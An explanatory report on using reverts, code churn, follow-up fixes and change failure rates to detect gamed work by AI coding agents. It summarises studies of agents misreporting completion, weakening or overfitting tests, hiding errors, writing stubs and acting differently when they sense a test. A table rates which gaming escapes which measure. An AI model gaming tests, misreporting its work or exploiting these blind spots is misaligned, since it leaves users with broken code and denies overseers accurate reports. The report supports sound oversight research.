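# Reverts, code churn and change failure rate as delayed signals of gamed work by AI coding agents

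## What is a gamed completion, and what gets recorded when one is accepted?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction from a person. Developers give it a task in ordinary language, often leave it to work alone, and come back to a finished change and a written summary. Since nobody watches every step, companies and researchers who want to know how much agents accomplish tend to count completed tasks, passed tests, merged changes and closed issues. These automatic counts are called completion telemetry.

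An agent can raise the counts without doing what the developer asked. The telemetry then records a success even though the code has a problem, and any correction has to come from another source. Software teams already keep records that might provide it: which changes they undo, which lines they rewrite soon after writing them, which bugs come back and which releases break the service. This evidence arrives only after a change is accepted, and engineers devised these measures to judge code and teams, not to detect cheating. Researchers have begun to apply them to agent-written code in general. No study yet seems to have started from changes known to be gamed and followed them to these outcomes, so much of what can be said about gamed work in particular is inference.

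### From request to deployment

In an invented but ordinary example, a user of a web shop's software reports that exporting orders to a spreadsheet crashes whenever an order has no delivery address. A maintainer opens an issue, a numbered entry in the project's list of bugs and feature requests, and assigns it to an agent. The issue tracker stores the number, the time and the assignee.

The agent reads the code, edits a few files and runs some commands. Its software can log this as a session, with the number of edits, the amount of text the model produced and a final status such as "completed". That status may mean only that the agent stopped and wrote a closing message.

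Automated tests run next. These small programs call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The log records whether each test passed or failed, but not whether any test tries an order without an address, which is the only thing the customer cares about.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews and either merges into the project or closes. The hosting platform stores the account that opened it, the lines added and deleted, the approvals and the time of the merge. If the pull request names the issue, platforms such as GitHub can close the issue automatically at the merge. A closed issue is therefore often just a result of the merge, not of a separate check that the bug is gone. Finally, the team deploys the new version by putting it on its servers. The deployment log records the version, the time and usually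 the result of a health check, which tests whether the service responds at all.

All of these entries can be accurate while the task remains undone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes real sessions that went wrong at three different points along this route. In one, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its branch (a separate line of work on the code) and reported "Done", but the pull request tracked a different branch and never received the work. In another, the agent told the user that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In a third, the agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version, whose process was still running.

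### What counts as gaming

A gamed completion is work that meets the visible test of success, or that the agent reports as done, but doesn't do what the developer asked. Once someone merges it into the codebase, it becomes a gamed change.

The best-known kinds of gamed completion involve the tests. An agent can weaken the tests instead of fixing the code, by loosening what a test expects, skipping it, or adding one that cannot fail. It can also fit the code to the tests, so that the program gives right answers only for the inputs they use. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from a nonprofit AI research institute, treats both as common in current agents.

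Other kinds of gamed completion don't require the agent to touch the tests. It can write code that suppresses an error. In the web shop, for example, the export no longer crashes on a missing address but produces an empty file without warning. The agent can also leave a stub, a placeholder with the name and interface of a finished function but no working code inside. Or its report can overstate what it did, in which case the code itself may contain no trick.

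Some frequencies come from model training, where an agent earns a reward for passing tests and so has the most to gain from gaming them. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports an automated review of one model's attempts at tasks built from GitHub pull requests. The review found overfitting to visible tests in 30.00% of attempts, tampering with the evaluation machinery in 8.25%, and tampering with the tests' standard of correctness in 3.69%. The paper calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and not every instance was a successful cheat. Attempts that tampered with the standard of correctness passed 47.29% of the time, against 59.99% for the model's attempts overall. Because the figures describe a single model in training, they are a poor guide to how often a released agent does the same in a customer's repository. They do show that the kinds of gaming differ widely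 in frequency and that the crude ones are rarer.

The Qwen Team also distinguishes between two kinds of false positives, which are wrong solutions that pass the tests. Some arise passively because the tests cover too little, and others arise because the agent actively exploited a weakness. The final code alone does not show which happened, so the team looked at the trajectory, the sequence of commands and edits that led to that code.

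Reverts, rewritten lines and service failures all result from the final code. Suppose one agent misunderstands the address problem and another deliberately hides the error. Neither merged change exports the order, and both lead to the same complaint and the same repair some weeks later. These later measures can therefore show that work failed, but not whether the agent gamed it or made an honest error, and gamed changes will make up an unknown share of the failures they count.

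### How common the problem is

The most direct evidence from everyday development is the November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. They used *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. The sessions come from public repositories, which store a project's code and its history. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they saved.

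Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete work report from each session that yielded one, 467 in all. They excluded sixteen reports as out of scope and another sixteen whose status they could not settle, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and command records that preceded it, and a second verified the result. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or if it made an identifiable assertion that went beyond what the records established, so a missing test alone was not enough.

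They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 had exactly one and 57 had three or more.

This figure shows that an agent's closing message is weak evidence that the work is complete, but it is not the rate of gamed completions. An agent can finish the work and still make an unfaithful claim about it. One agent in the study's case material correctly created four to-do files, then reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14 when it was 10. The sample also comes from early adopters who work in public and agreed to logging, and the researchers decline to extend the percentage to the whole collection.

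Yang and colleagues sorted false claims by type using a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then conceded the point. Of the 339 disputed claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task, 13.3% misreported an observation such as a file count, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong thing. A claim could fall into more than one category. These shares cover only claims that users challenged, so they leave out the overstatements that would reach the codebase unnoticed.

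In one case, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them, and explained that this "ensures tables exist" before other components looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only when challenged. The routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment, so the added calls had no effect. The case doesn't show whether the agent was careless or settled for work that looked finished. If the developer had accepted the report and merged the change without restarting, the telemetry would have recorded another completed task.

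Even a caught overstatement takes extra work to handle. The challenged cases took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, though the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which judges each claim in a report using the session records that precede it. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and follows the categories from the disputed cases. Measured against the researchers' own labels, it caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. Teams that keep session logs can run this kind of check before merging, as an alternative to the slower measures, but it can't be used when only the repository survives.

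A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting by the agent. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. This suggests that agents improved at the work faster than at describing it, though the study counted only problems that developers noticed and objected to.

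Controlled tests don't depend on complaints. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window, so an agent could have read everything. The researchers checked only whether the agent had done the work it reported, not what it intended. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

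Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9%. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either explicitly claimed a full review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The researchers had planted defects in the files. When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they touched every file. When agents admitted a gap, they missed even more, 76.8%, but the user knew that something remained to be checked.

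That link between a false claim and a missed defect matters because later measures such as reverts can detect gamed work only if it leaves a real fault. However, the tasks were reviews, not code changes. Smyth and colleagues also made them demanding on purpose, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

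Cheating rates vary widely by model in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026. Its cheating test measured the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test defines cheating more broadly than gamed code. For example, Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB item another team was still using.

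With a spread of that size, a finding about "agent code" depends heavily on which agents wrote it, and results from older models may not hold for current ones. Low scores also need some caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a self-described tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. If newer models behave better when they recognise a test, laboratory rates will understate how often they take such shortcuts in ordinary work.

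User complaints are a poor record of gamed completions. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Its classifier labelled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking, the usual research term for gaming a measure of success, and 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. Either such gaming is rarer than other misbehaviour or people seldom notice it. The second explanation is at least plausible, because a gamed completion by definition looks like a success.

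### The later measures

The measures below are all taken only after a change is in the codebase. The right-hand column shows how the web shop's faulty export might show up in each.

| Measure | What it counts | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | A later change that undoes an earlier one | A maintainer backs out the agent's change |
| Code churn | The share or amount of recently written code that developers change or delete within a set period (definitions vary) | Someone rewrites 30 of the agent's 40 lines within two weeks |
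| Code survival | How long a merged line stays unmodified | The other ten lines stand for a year |
| Follow-up fix | A later change that repairs a defect in a specific merged change | A second pull request handles the missing address properly |
| Corrective maintenance | Later edits that repair faults, as opposed to adding features or tidying | The same repair, counted with all other repairs to the export code |
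| Reopened bug | A bug report that someone marked resolved and later made active again | The customer finds an empty file and the maintainer reopens the issue |
| Change failure rate | The share of deployments that cause a failure needing immediate repair | The release breaks all exports, one such failure in 50 deployments: 2% |
| Rework rate | The share of deployments that a team makes unplanned, to repair a problem in production | The team ships an emergency release that same evening |
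| Incident | A recorded disruption or degradation of a running service | The engineer on duty logs an outage of the export page |

Attribution means linking a later failure to the change that caused it and to the person or agent that wrote the change. Without it, a team knows that exports broke but not that an agent's pull request broke them.

### Four statistical terms

Studies of these outcomes mostly compare agent-written code with human-written code and report the comparison in a few standard forms. The numbers in the examples are invented.

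An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. If maintainers revert 100 of 1,000 agent changes and 50 of 1,000 human changes, the odds of a revert are 100 to 900 (0.111) for agents and 50 to 950 (0.053) for humans, and the odds ratio is about 2.1. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages, which is 2.0 here. The difference between them grows as the outcome becomes more common, and "twice the odds" then no longer means "twice as often".

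A hazard ratio compares how soon an event tends to happen in two groups, and 1 means no difference. Suppose that each week developers modify 3% of the agent-written lines that are still untouched and 2% of the untouched human-written lines. The hazard ratio is then about 1.5, and after ten weeks roughly 74% of the agent lines would remain as written, against 82% of the human lines. Researchers use this measure for code survival because it can include lines that nobody has modified by the end of the study.

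A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the revert example, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.0, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With a tenth of the data, 10 reverts in 100 against 5 in 100, the odds ratio is still 2.1, but the interval widens to about 0.7 to 6.4. That range includes 1, so agents and humans may do equally well. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for mislabelled changes or an unrepresentative set of projects.

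The last term, within-repository comparison, means comparing agent and human code only inside the same project. Suppose project A reverts 10% of all changes and project B reverts 2%, whoever writes them. Agents make 900 changes in A and 100 in B, while humans make 100 in A and 900 in B. In the pooled data, agents have 92 reverts in 1,000 changes and humans have 28, so agents look more than three times worse even though both have the same revert rate within each project.

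## How could a gamed change later show up as a failure?

A gamed change can be faulty for years without affecting any of these measures. Four things have to happen before it affects one. The faulty code must run under conditions that trigger the fault. Someone must notice that the result is wrong. A developer must trace the problem to the change that caused it. The developer must then respond in a way that the measure counts. If any of these doesn't happen, the change looks the same in the records as a sound one.

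The chance of a negative record is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(record) = P(run) × P(noticed | run) × P(traced | noticed) × P(counted | traced)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition assumes that all the earlier steps happened. The probabilities must all cover the same period, because a fault that nobody has encountered after 90 days may still surface after 200.

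For example, the web shop's export now produces an empty file when an order has no address. Using invented numbers, let the chance that someone exports such an order within 90 days be 60%. There is then a 50% chance that this person recognizes the empty file as an error instead of assuming there were no orders that day, and a 70% chance that a developer traces the error to the agent's change. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%. The developer then reverts the change in 10% of cases, submits a follow-up fix that names the change in 50%, and corrects the code during other work in 40%. A count of reverts would therefore have a 2.1% chance of including the fault, and a count of follow-up fixes would have a 10.5% chance.

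If the export had crashed instead, the user would almost certainly have noticed, and the error message would have pointed to the faulty line. Assuming a 95% chance that the user notices and a 90% chance that the problem is traced, the chance of reaching the developer's response rises from 21% to 51%. In this example, hiding the error more than halves the chance of a later record, although the customer is no better off.

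A gamed change can also enter the records in other ways. Code churn counts rewritten lines whatever the reason, so a developer who reworks the export for a new feature adds to churn even if they notice no fault. A developer reading the code may also spot a stub that has never run.

Gamed work on a requested feature may come to light more easily than an ordinary bug, because the person who asked for the feature will probably try it. They are less likely to check things the request only implied, such as sensible error handling, working tests or correct results on unusual input.

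### Running the faulty code

A project's own tests are the first thing likely to run new code, but they often don't run it. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. They took merged changes from projects they could build, removed any tests the agent had changed or added, and recorded which of the agent's new lines the existing tests ran. The tests ran 61.5% of those lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and they ran none in 1,079 of 1,664 Python pull requests (64.8%).

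The agents' own tests filled only part of the gap in coverage. They added any coverage of the new lines in only 136 (22.5%) of 605 Python pull requests that changed both code and tests. Most of the other pull requests added new tests too, but those tests ran different code. Much agent-written Python may therefore not be properly tested until after release.

Error handling had some of the lowest test coverage. Tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines in try-catch blocks, which define what a program does when an operation fails. They missed 86.0% in Java, though the Java sample was only 43 lines. Ordinary use doesn't reach many of these lines either, because they run only when something fails.

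### Noticing the wrong result

Suppressing an error makes a fault harder to notice even when the code runs. *AIRA* (2026), a proposed framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes systems that meet a failure and continue "in a degraded state that nothing in the output makes visible". In the web shop, the customer gets a file, the server reports success and the error log stays empty. The agent's change looks like an improvement because error counts fall after it.

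Code that can hide errors in this way seems to be spreading. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear, a code analytics company, found 47% more of it in 2026 than in its base year. The figure comes from 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, which GitClear studied with GitKraken, a maker of developer tools. GitClear measured the density of blocks that catch errors, operators that skip over missing values, and stubbed methods that suppress signs of unexpected input. Many such constructs are good practice, so the figure doesn't show that 47% more faults are hidden. It also compares years, not agents with humans, and only about a quarter of the commits (saved sets of edits) were AI-assisted.

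GitClear also reports that changes to code nobody had touched for over a year have fallen 74% since 2023. If developers return to old code less often, they have fewer chances to notice a fault that produces no symptoms while reading it.

An agent can also solve the wrong problem without breaking anything. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, in which the correct fix was to remove an unwanted data conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude instead submitted a change that added a warning and kept the conversion. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs. Running either agent again would have raised no suspicion, because the results were consistent. This was a misreading, not gaming, but a gamed change that left the old behaviour in place would be just as hard to notice.

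Security flaws are even harder to detect, because a team can run vulnerable code daily for years and see correct results until an attacker supplies input that triggers the flaw. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 repair runs by seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one in six. The tasks came from two security-focused datasets, so that share is weak evidence of the rate in everyday work.

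### Fixes that change nothing

Performance fixes give the clearest evidence on merged work that fails without being noticed, because a fix that doesn't speed up a program usually doesn't break it either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 pull requests that aimed to make software run faster or use fewer resources, among 71,677 agent pull requests in AIDev. From the merged fixes that also changed a test, they chose 30 that they could rebuild and measure.

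They built each project as it stood just before and just after the merge, then ran the same operation on both versions at three workload sizes, with twelve runs per version at each size. A fix counted as successful if the new version beat the old one by at least 5% at the largest workload and the difference was statistically significant. If the pull request claimed a specific gain, the confidence interval for the measured gain also had to reach that number.

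Eighteen of the 30 fixes achieved the speedup they claimed. Three were faster but fell short of their claims, and nine showed no significant gain or made things worse. The accompanying tests were little help in identifying which fixes worked. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests couldn't show that the fix worked.

Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new versions. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in a way not mentioned in the description. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on input that the function was meant to handle and that the old version had handled. One fix to a permission check, for example, let a failed condition in a child role override access that the parent role had granted. Another introduced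 a search that missed items if a program had added them in descending order. The project later repaired the search, but the researchers mention no other repairs and did not study reverts.

Such a fix can leave little trace. In an example from outside the 30, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, submitted a change to the audio library wavesurfer.js that was supposed to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The owner merged the 19 lines four minutes later without a comment. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recomputes the data each time it draws from decoded audio, and users see a correct picture at the old speed.

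Reverting that change would not help, because the program would be exactly as slow as before. A revert helps when a change has broken something that used to work. When a gamed fix leaves the original bug in place and adds no new one, a developer has to write another fix, so reverts are likely to undercount this kind of failure.

The study doesn't show that any agent cheated, and the failure rate it found may be higher than the rate for performance fixes in general. The researchers needed projects they could build and measure easily, which favoured small, self-contained changes, the kind whose gains disappear most easily.

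### Tests that cannot fail

An agent that adds an empty test, or removes the checks from an existing one, can't cause an outage by that edit alone, because customers don't run a project's tests. The damage comes later, when the test fails to catch a fault. Suppose an agent removes the checks from the export test in March and a human developer breaks the export in May. The test still passes, the release fails and the team reverts the May change. The failure counts against the developer who broke the export, and no failure is recorded against the agent's change.

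*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026), the best large comparison, gives no sign that agents tamper with existing tests on a large scale. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, and 18,375 of the pull requests showed signs of agent involvement. Among changes of similar size in the same repository, pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often than human ones (odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58), but modified existing tests less often (0.70 to 0.76) and deleted them less often (0.51 to 0.77).

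These totals can't rule out tampering, because most edits to tests are legitimate maintenance. Agents could do much less maintenance than humans and somewhat more tampering, and still edit tests less overall. Neglected maintenance is also a problem. Shang and colleagues, whose benchmark Milanese and colleagues cite, found that agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour.

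Milanese and colleagues also counted tests that contained no checks. These made up 6.4% of new tests in agent-supported work and 10.6% in human work. Part of that gap may exist because humans more often put checks in separate helper routines, which the count excludes. Among modified tests, 0.79% lost all their checks in agent-supported work, compared with 0.49% in human work. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and the researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether agents weaken tests more often. The count also excludes subtler weakening, such as replacing a check that a file contains a particular order with a check that the file exists.

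### Tracing the cause and counting the response

A fault can be obvious and still hard to trace if its symptoms appear far from its cause. This can happen when an agent replaces outside software with a stub. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. One agent system, SetupX, got the tests to pass anyway in all 16 runs where its instructions didn't forbid replacing the package, and in 15 of the 24 runs where they did. The systems recorded most of the runs with a faked package as successes. These were laboratory tasks, not merged changes. In a real project, the failure would appear wherever the program first relied on the missing package, perhaps in code that the agent never touched.

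A study may not count a repair even when the maintainer diagnoses the fault correctly and fixes it promptly. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes two recent studies with different rules. Kraishan counts any later commit that touches the pull request's most-changed file within 90 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count only a verified fix to the same file within 30 days. If the web shop's maintainer repairs the export file on day 45, only Kraishan's measure includes the repair. If the maintainer handles the missing address in a different file, neither measure includes it.

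### Which measures would register which kinds of gaming

The ratings below are based on the reasoning above, not on measurements. They apply if people use the affected feature and the team keeps the relevant record. "No" means the measure would register the problem only by coincidence.

| Kind of gaming | Revert | Churn or short survival | Follow-up fix or corrective maintenance | Reopened bug | Change failure rate, rework rate or incident |
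|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened test, with the original bug still present | Might | Might | Probably | Probably | Might |
| Code that works only for the tested inputs | Might | Probably | Probably | Probably | Might |
| Stub in place of a working feature | Might | Probably | Probably | Might | Might |
| Suppressed error | Might | Might | Might | Might | No |
| Overstated report, with part of the work missing | No | No | Might | Probably | No |
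| Added test that cannot fail | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code that never takes effect | No | No | No | Might | No |

Reopened bugs are a comparatively good signal of gamed changes because the person who reported the problem has a reason to check the result. They lose that advantage if the request came from inside the team and nobody filed an issue, or if the customer files a new report instead of reopening the old one. Measures based on deployments and incidents are the weakest signals. A suppressed error, for instance, leaves the service responding normally, so nobody has a reason to make an emergency release.

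Unused code can avoid showing up as a failure in any of the measures because it never runs. An agent might write a correct address check that no other part of the program calls. If nobody tries the case the check was meant to handle, nobody has a reason to complain. Developers also have little reason to edit a function that nothing uses or a test that always passes, so those lines may last for years. A study that treated long survival as a sign of quality would rate them highly.

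### How an average hides a large risk

Even if some gamed changes lead to reverts, a team that looks only at its overall revert rate may miss them, because most of the changes counted in that rate are sound or have ordinary bugs.

Let g be the share of merged changes that are gamed, r0 the revert rate among the other changes, and rg the revert rate among the gamed ones. Out of N changes, (1 − g) × N are not gamed and produce (1 − g) × N × r0 reverts. The gamed changes produce g × N × rg. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

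overall rate = (1 − g) × r0 + g × rg

In an invented example, 5% of merged changes are gamed (g), and developers revert 4% of those (rg) and 0.4% of the rest (r0). Out of 10,000 merged changes, 500 are gamed, and developers revert 20 of them along with 38 of the other 9,500. The overall revert rate is 0.58%, compared with 0.4% if there were no gaming. Although a gamed change is ten times as likely to be reverted as any other, gaming raises the overall rate by less than half, and 480 of the 500 gamed changes are still in the codebase.

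An increase of that size is easy to confuse with one that has another cause. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's changes at about half the human rate and those of Devin, another coding agent, at about 1.3 times the human rate. Switching agents could therefore change a team's revert rate more than the gaming in the example does. In a small project, chance alone could also change it that much.

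The assumed tenfold risk may also be too high. If four fifths of the gamed changes were of the quiet kinds, and developers reverted those at the ordinary rate of 0.4%, they would have to revert 18.4% of the other gamed changes for the overall rate among gamed changes to reach 4%.

A team also cannot work out the amount of gaming from the overall revert rate. A rate of 0.58% could result if 5% of changes are gamed and 4% of those are reverted, or if 20% are gamed and 1.3% of those are reverted. It could also result from a rise in ordinary bugs with no gaming at all.

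Gaming can even lower the overall revert rate. If agents mostly hide errors that would otherwise have caused crashes, developers may revert gamed changes less often than other changes. If 5% of changes are gamed and developers revert 0.2% of those, the overall rate falls from 0.4% to 0.39%, and more gaming would lower it further.

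## Do reverts expose gamed changes?

A developer has to decide to revert a change, so a revert is a fairly clear judgement against it. How useful reverts are for finding gamed work depends on how often developers revert changes, why they do it, and whether anyone can find the reverts in the records. Published revert rates for agent-written pull requests range from about 1 in 840 to 1 in 7, largely because researchers count different things.

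### How studies find a revert

Git is the version control system that most software projects use. According to its documentation, the revert command adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one. The new commit removes the lines that the earlier one added and restores the lines that it deleted, but the earlier commit stays in the history. In the web shop, a revert would return the export code to its earlier state, so an order without an address would crash the export again.

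A revert commit's message begins with "Revert" and includes the 40-character identifier of the commit it undoes, unless the developer edits the message. In *Why are Commits being Reverted?*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) searched for this text in two projects at Sony Mobile and four open-source ones. The search identifies which commit the developer undid, but it misses reverts whose messages are worded differently. Firefox developers, for instance, write "backout" or "backed out" (Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt, 2015, *Patch rejection in Firefox*).

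Branch names can also link a revert to the original pull request. GitHub's revert function creates a branch whose name contains that pull request's number. Searching for these names misses reverts that developers make with the Git command or on a branch they named themselves.

A third method compares the code rather than the message. *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) combined it with a message search. The paper labelled a commit as reverted if, in at least one source file, a later commit removed exactly the lines the earlier one had inserted and restored exactly the lines it had removed. This found reverts in Hadoop, a data-processing framework, where the message announced a revert but didn't identify the reverted commit. Because one matching file is enough, the rule also catches some partial reverts. It could also mislabel unrelated edits as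 reverts, such as when one developer switches a setting on and another switches it off a year later.

Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories*, used a stricter rule that compared each commit only with the next one. They found 5,083 full reverts and 958 partial ones in 100 Java projects. Partial removals may be more common than that suggests, because a commit that deletes half of a change and rewrites the other half doesn't fit the rule.

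Suppose the agent's change to the web shop added 12 lines that hide the error. If the maintainer deletes them in a commit titled "Clean up export", a search of commit messages misses the removal, but content matching finds it if the commit changes nothing else in that file. If the maintainer replaces the 12 lines with eight that handle a missing address properly, neither method detects the rewrite. If the maintainer leaves the 12 lines alone and adds a check in front of them, which developers call fixing forward, there is no removal to find.

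The method used to identify reverts may affect the measured rate considerably, even for ordinary code. In Gerrit, a code review tool, Shimagaki and colleagues found that 0.6% of commits were reverted using commit messages alone, while Yan and colleagues found 1.46% using both messages and content. The second study covered many more commits, so changes in the project's habits may also have contributed to the difference.

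### Why developers revert

Developers routinely reverted commits before coding agents existed. In ten open-source Java projects, Yan and colleagues found that developers had reverted 3,171 of 125,241 commits (2.53%), with rates from 1.21% in Jenkins to 4.66% in HBase. The highest rate Shimagaki and colleagues found was 5%, in a Sony Mobile project.

Many of those reverts had nothing to do with bad code. Shimagaki and colleagues read commit messages and review discussions, surveyed some of the developers, and identified 13 reasons for reverting. Some were problems with the code, such as compilation errors, incomplete fixes and new bugs. But developers also removed temporary workarounds once a supplier delivered the real fix, dropped features that nobody wanted any more, and took out debugging messages. In the two Sony Mobile projects, which build on code from Google and Qualcomm, 80% and 86%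 of the explained reverts had causes outside the development team, a category that also includes faults that users reported. In two versions of Android, 71% and 72% of the explained reverts had internal causes, mostly compilation errors and new bugs.

Developers sometimes revert changes for trivial reasons. In one case reported by Wen and colleagues, a Hadoop developer reverted a bug fix because the commit message lacked an issue number.

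In the study by Yan and colleagues, only 1,223 of the 3,171 reverted commits (39%) also appeared on a list of commits that introduced defects. A tool made the list by tracing bug fixes back to the code they repaired. The tool may have missed faulty commits that developers reverted without a separate fix, so the true share could be higher.

Developers often don't record why they reverted a commit. Shimagaki and colleagues could classify only 1,473 of 3,104 reverting commits (47%), mainly because so many Android commit messages contained no explanation. One Android developer wrote in a review, "I can't remember what the original reason for the revert was". A researcher looking for gamed changes among reverts would have the same problem.

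The time to a revert depends on who finds the fault. In the Sony Mobile and Android projects, the median was between one and six days when people close to the change found a new bug. It was between 22 and 83 days when the report came from users, broadly defined to include customers and other teams. Gamed changes probably tend to be caught by users and reverted later, because they have already passed the tests that catch ordinary breakage early.

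Firefox's process distinguishes two kinds of revert, early and late backouts. After a developer commits a patch, a server builds the browser for several platforms and runs the automated tests, which takes hours. If the build or a test fails, someone reverts the patch in an "early backout". If everything passes but a tester later finds that the patch doesn't resolve the issue, the revert is a "late backout". A patch that games the automated tests would normally escape an early backout, so the number of late backouts is a better signal of gaming than the combined total. Souza and colleagues found that Firefox developers rejected 75% of inappropriate changes within four days.

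### Revert rates for five coding agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan's 90-day study of merged pull requests, compares agents and humans in the most detail. It uses 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev and 4,027 human ones, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). For a matched baseline, Kraishan took human pull requests only from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, and capped the number from any one repository.

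AIDev has no record of what happens after a merge, so Kraishan used GitHub to get the later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if any of those commits had a revert-style message.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
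| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Humans | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 (baseline) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from humans. For the other three agents the interval includes 1.

The human rate of 11.5% is surprisingly high compared with the 1% to 5% of commits that developers reverted in the older studies. A pull request can contain several commits, which would raise its chance of a revert somewhat. A more likely cause is that a pull request can count as reverted when a revert-style commit on the same file undoes some other change. For example, if an agent's pull request mostly edits the web shop's export file, and a maintainer later reverts a colleague's change to the column order in that file, the agent's pull request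 counts as reverted although its code is untouched.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If 1% of all commits in a project are reverts, spread randomly across files, then a file that receives 12 commits in 90 days has a 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4%, chance of at least one revert. That is almost exactly Kraishan's human rate, even if no one reverts the pull request itself. With five commits the chance is 4.9%, and with 20 it is 18.2%. These inputs are invented, so the calculation shows only that unrelated reverts could account for most of Kraishan's reverts, not how many were actually unrelated.

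However, busy files don't explain how the agents rank by revert rate. The files changed in Copilot's pull requests received the fewest later commits of any group, yet Copilot had the second-highest revert rate. The files changed in Codex's pull requests received slightly more later commits than the files changed in human pull requests, yet Codex had the lowest revert rate.

Differences between projects could explain part of it, because the agent and human pull requests are only loosely matched. The revert table covers 23,248 agent pull requests, but only 9,750 agent pull requests came from the 810 repositories used for the human baseline, so at least 58% of those in the table came from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison. If Codex is popular in projects whose developers rarely revert changes, or rarely label reverts as such, its revert rate would be low regardless of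 the quality of its code. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, as Kraishan points out.

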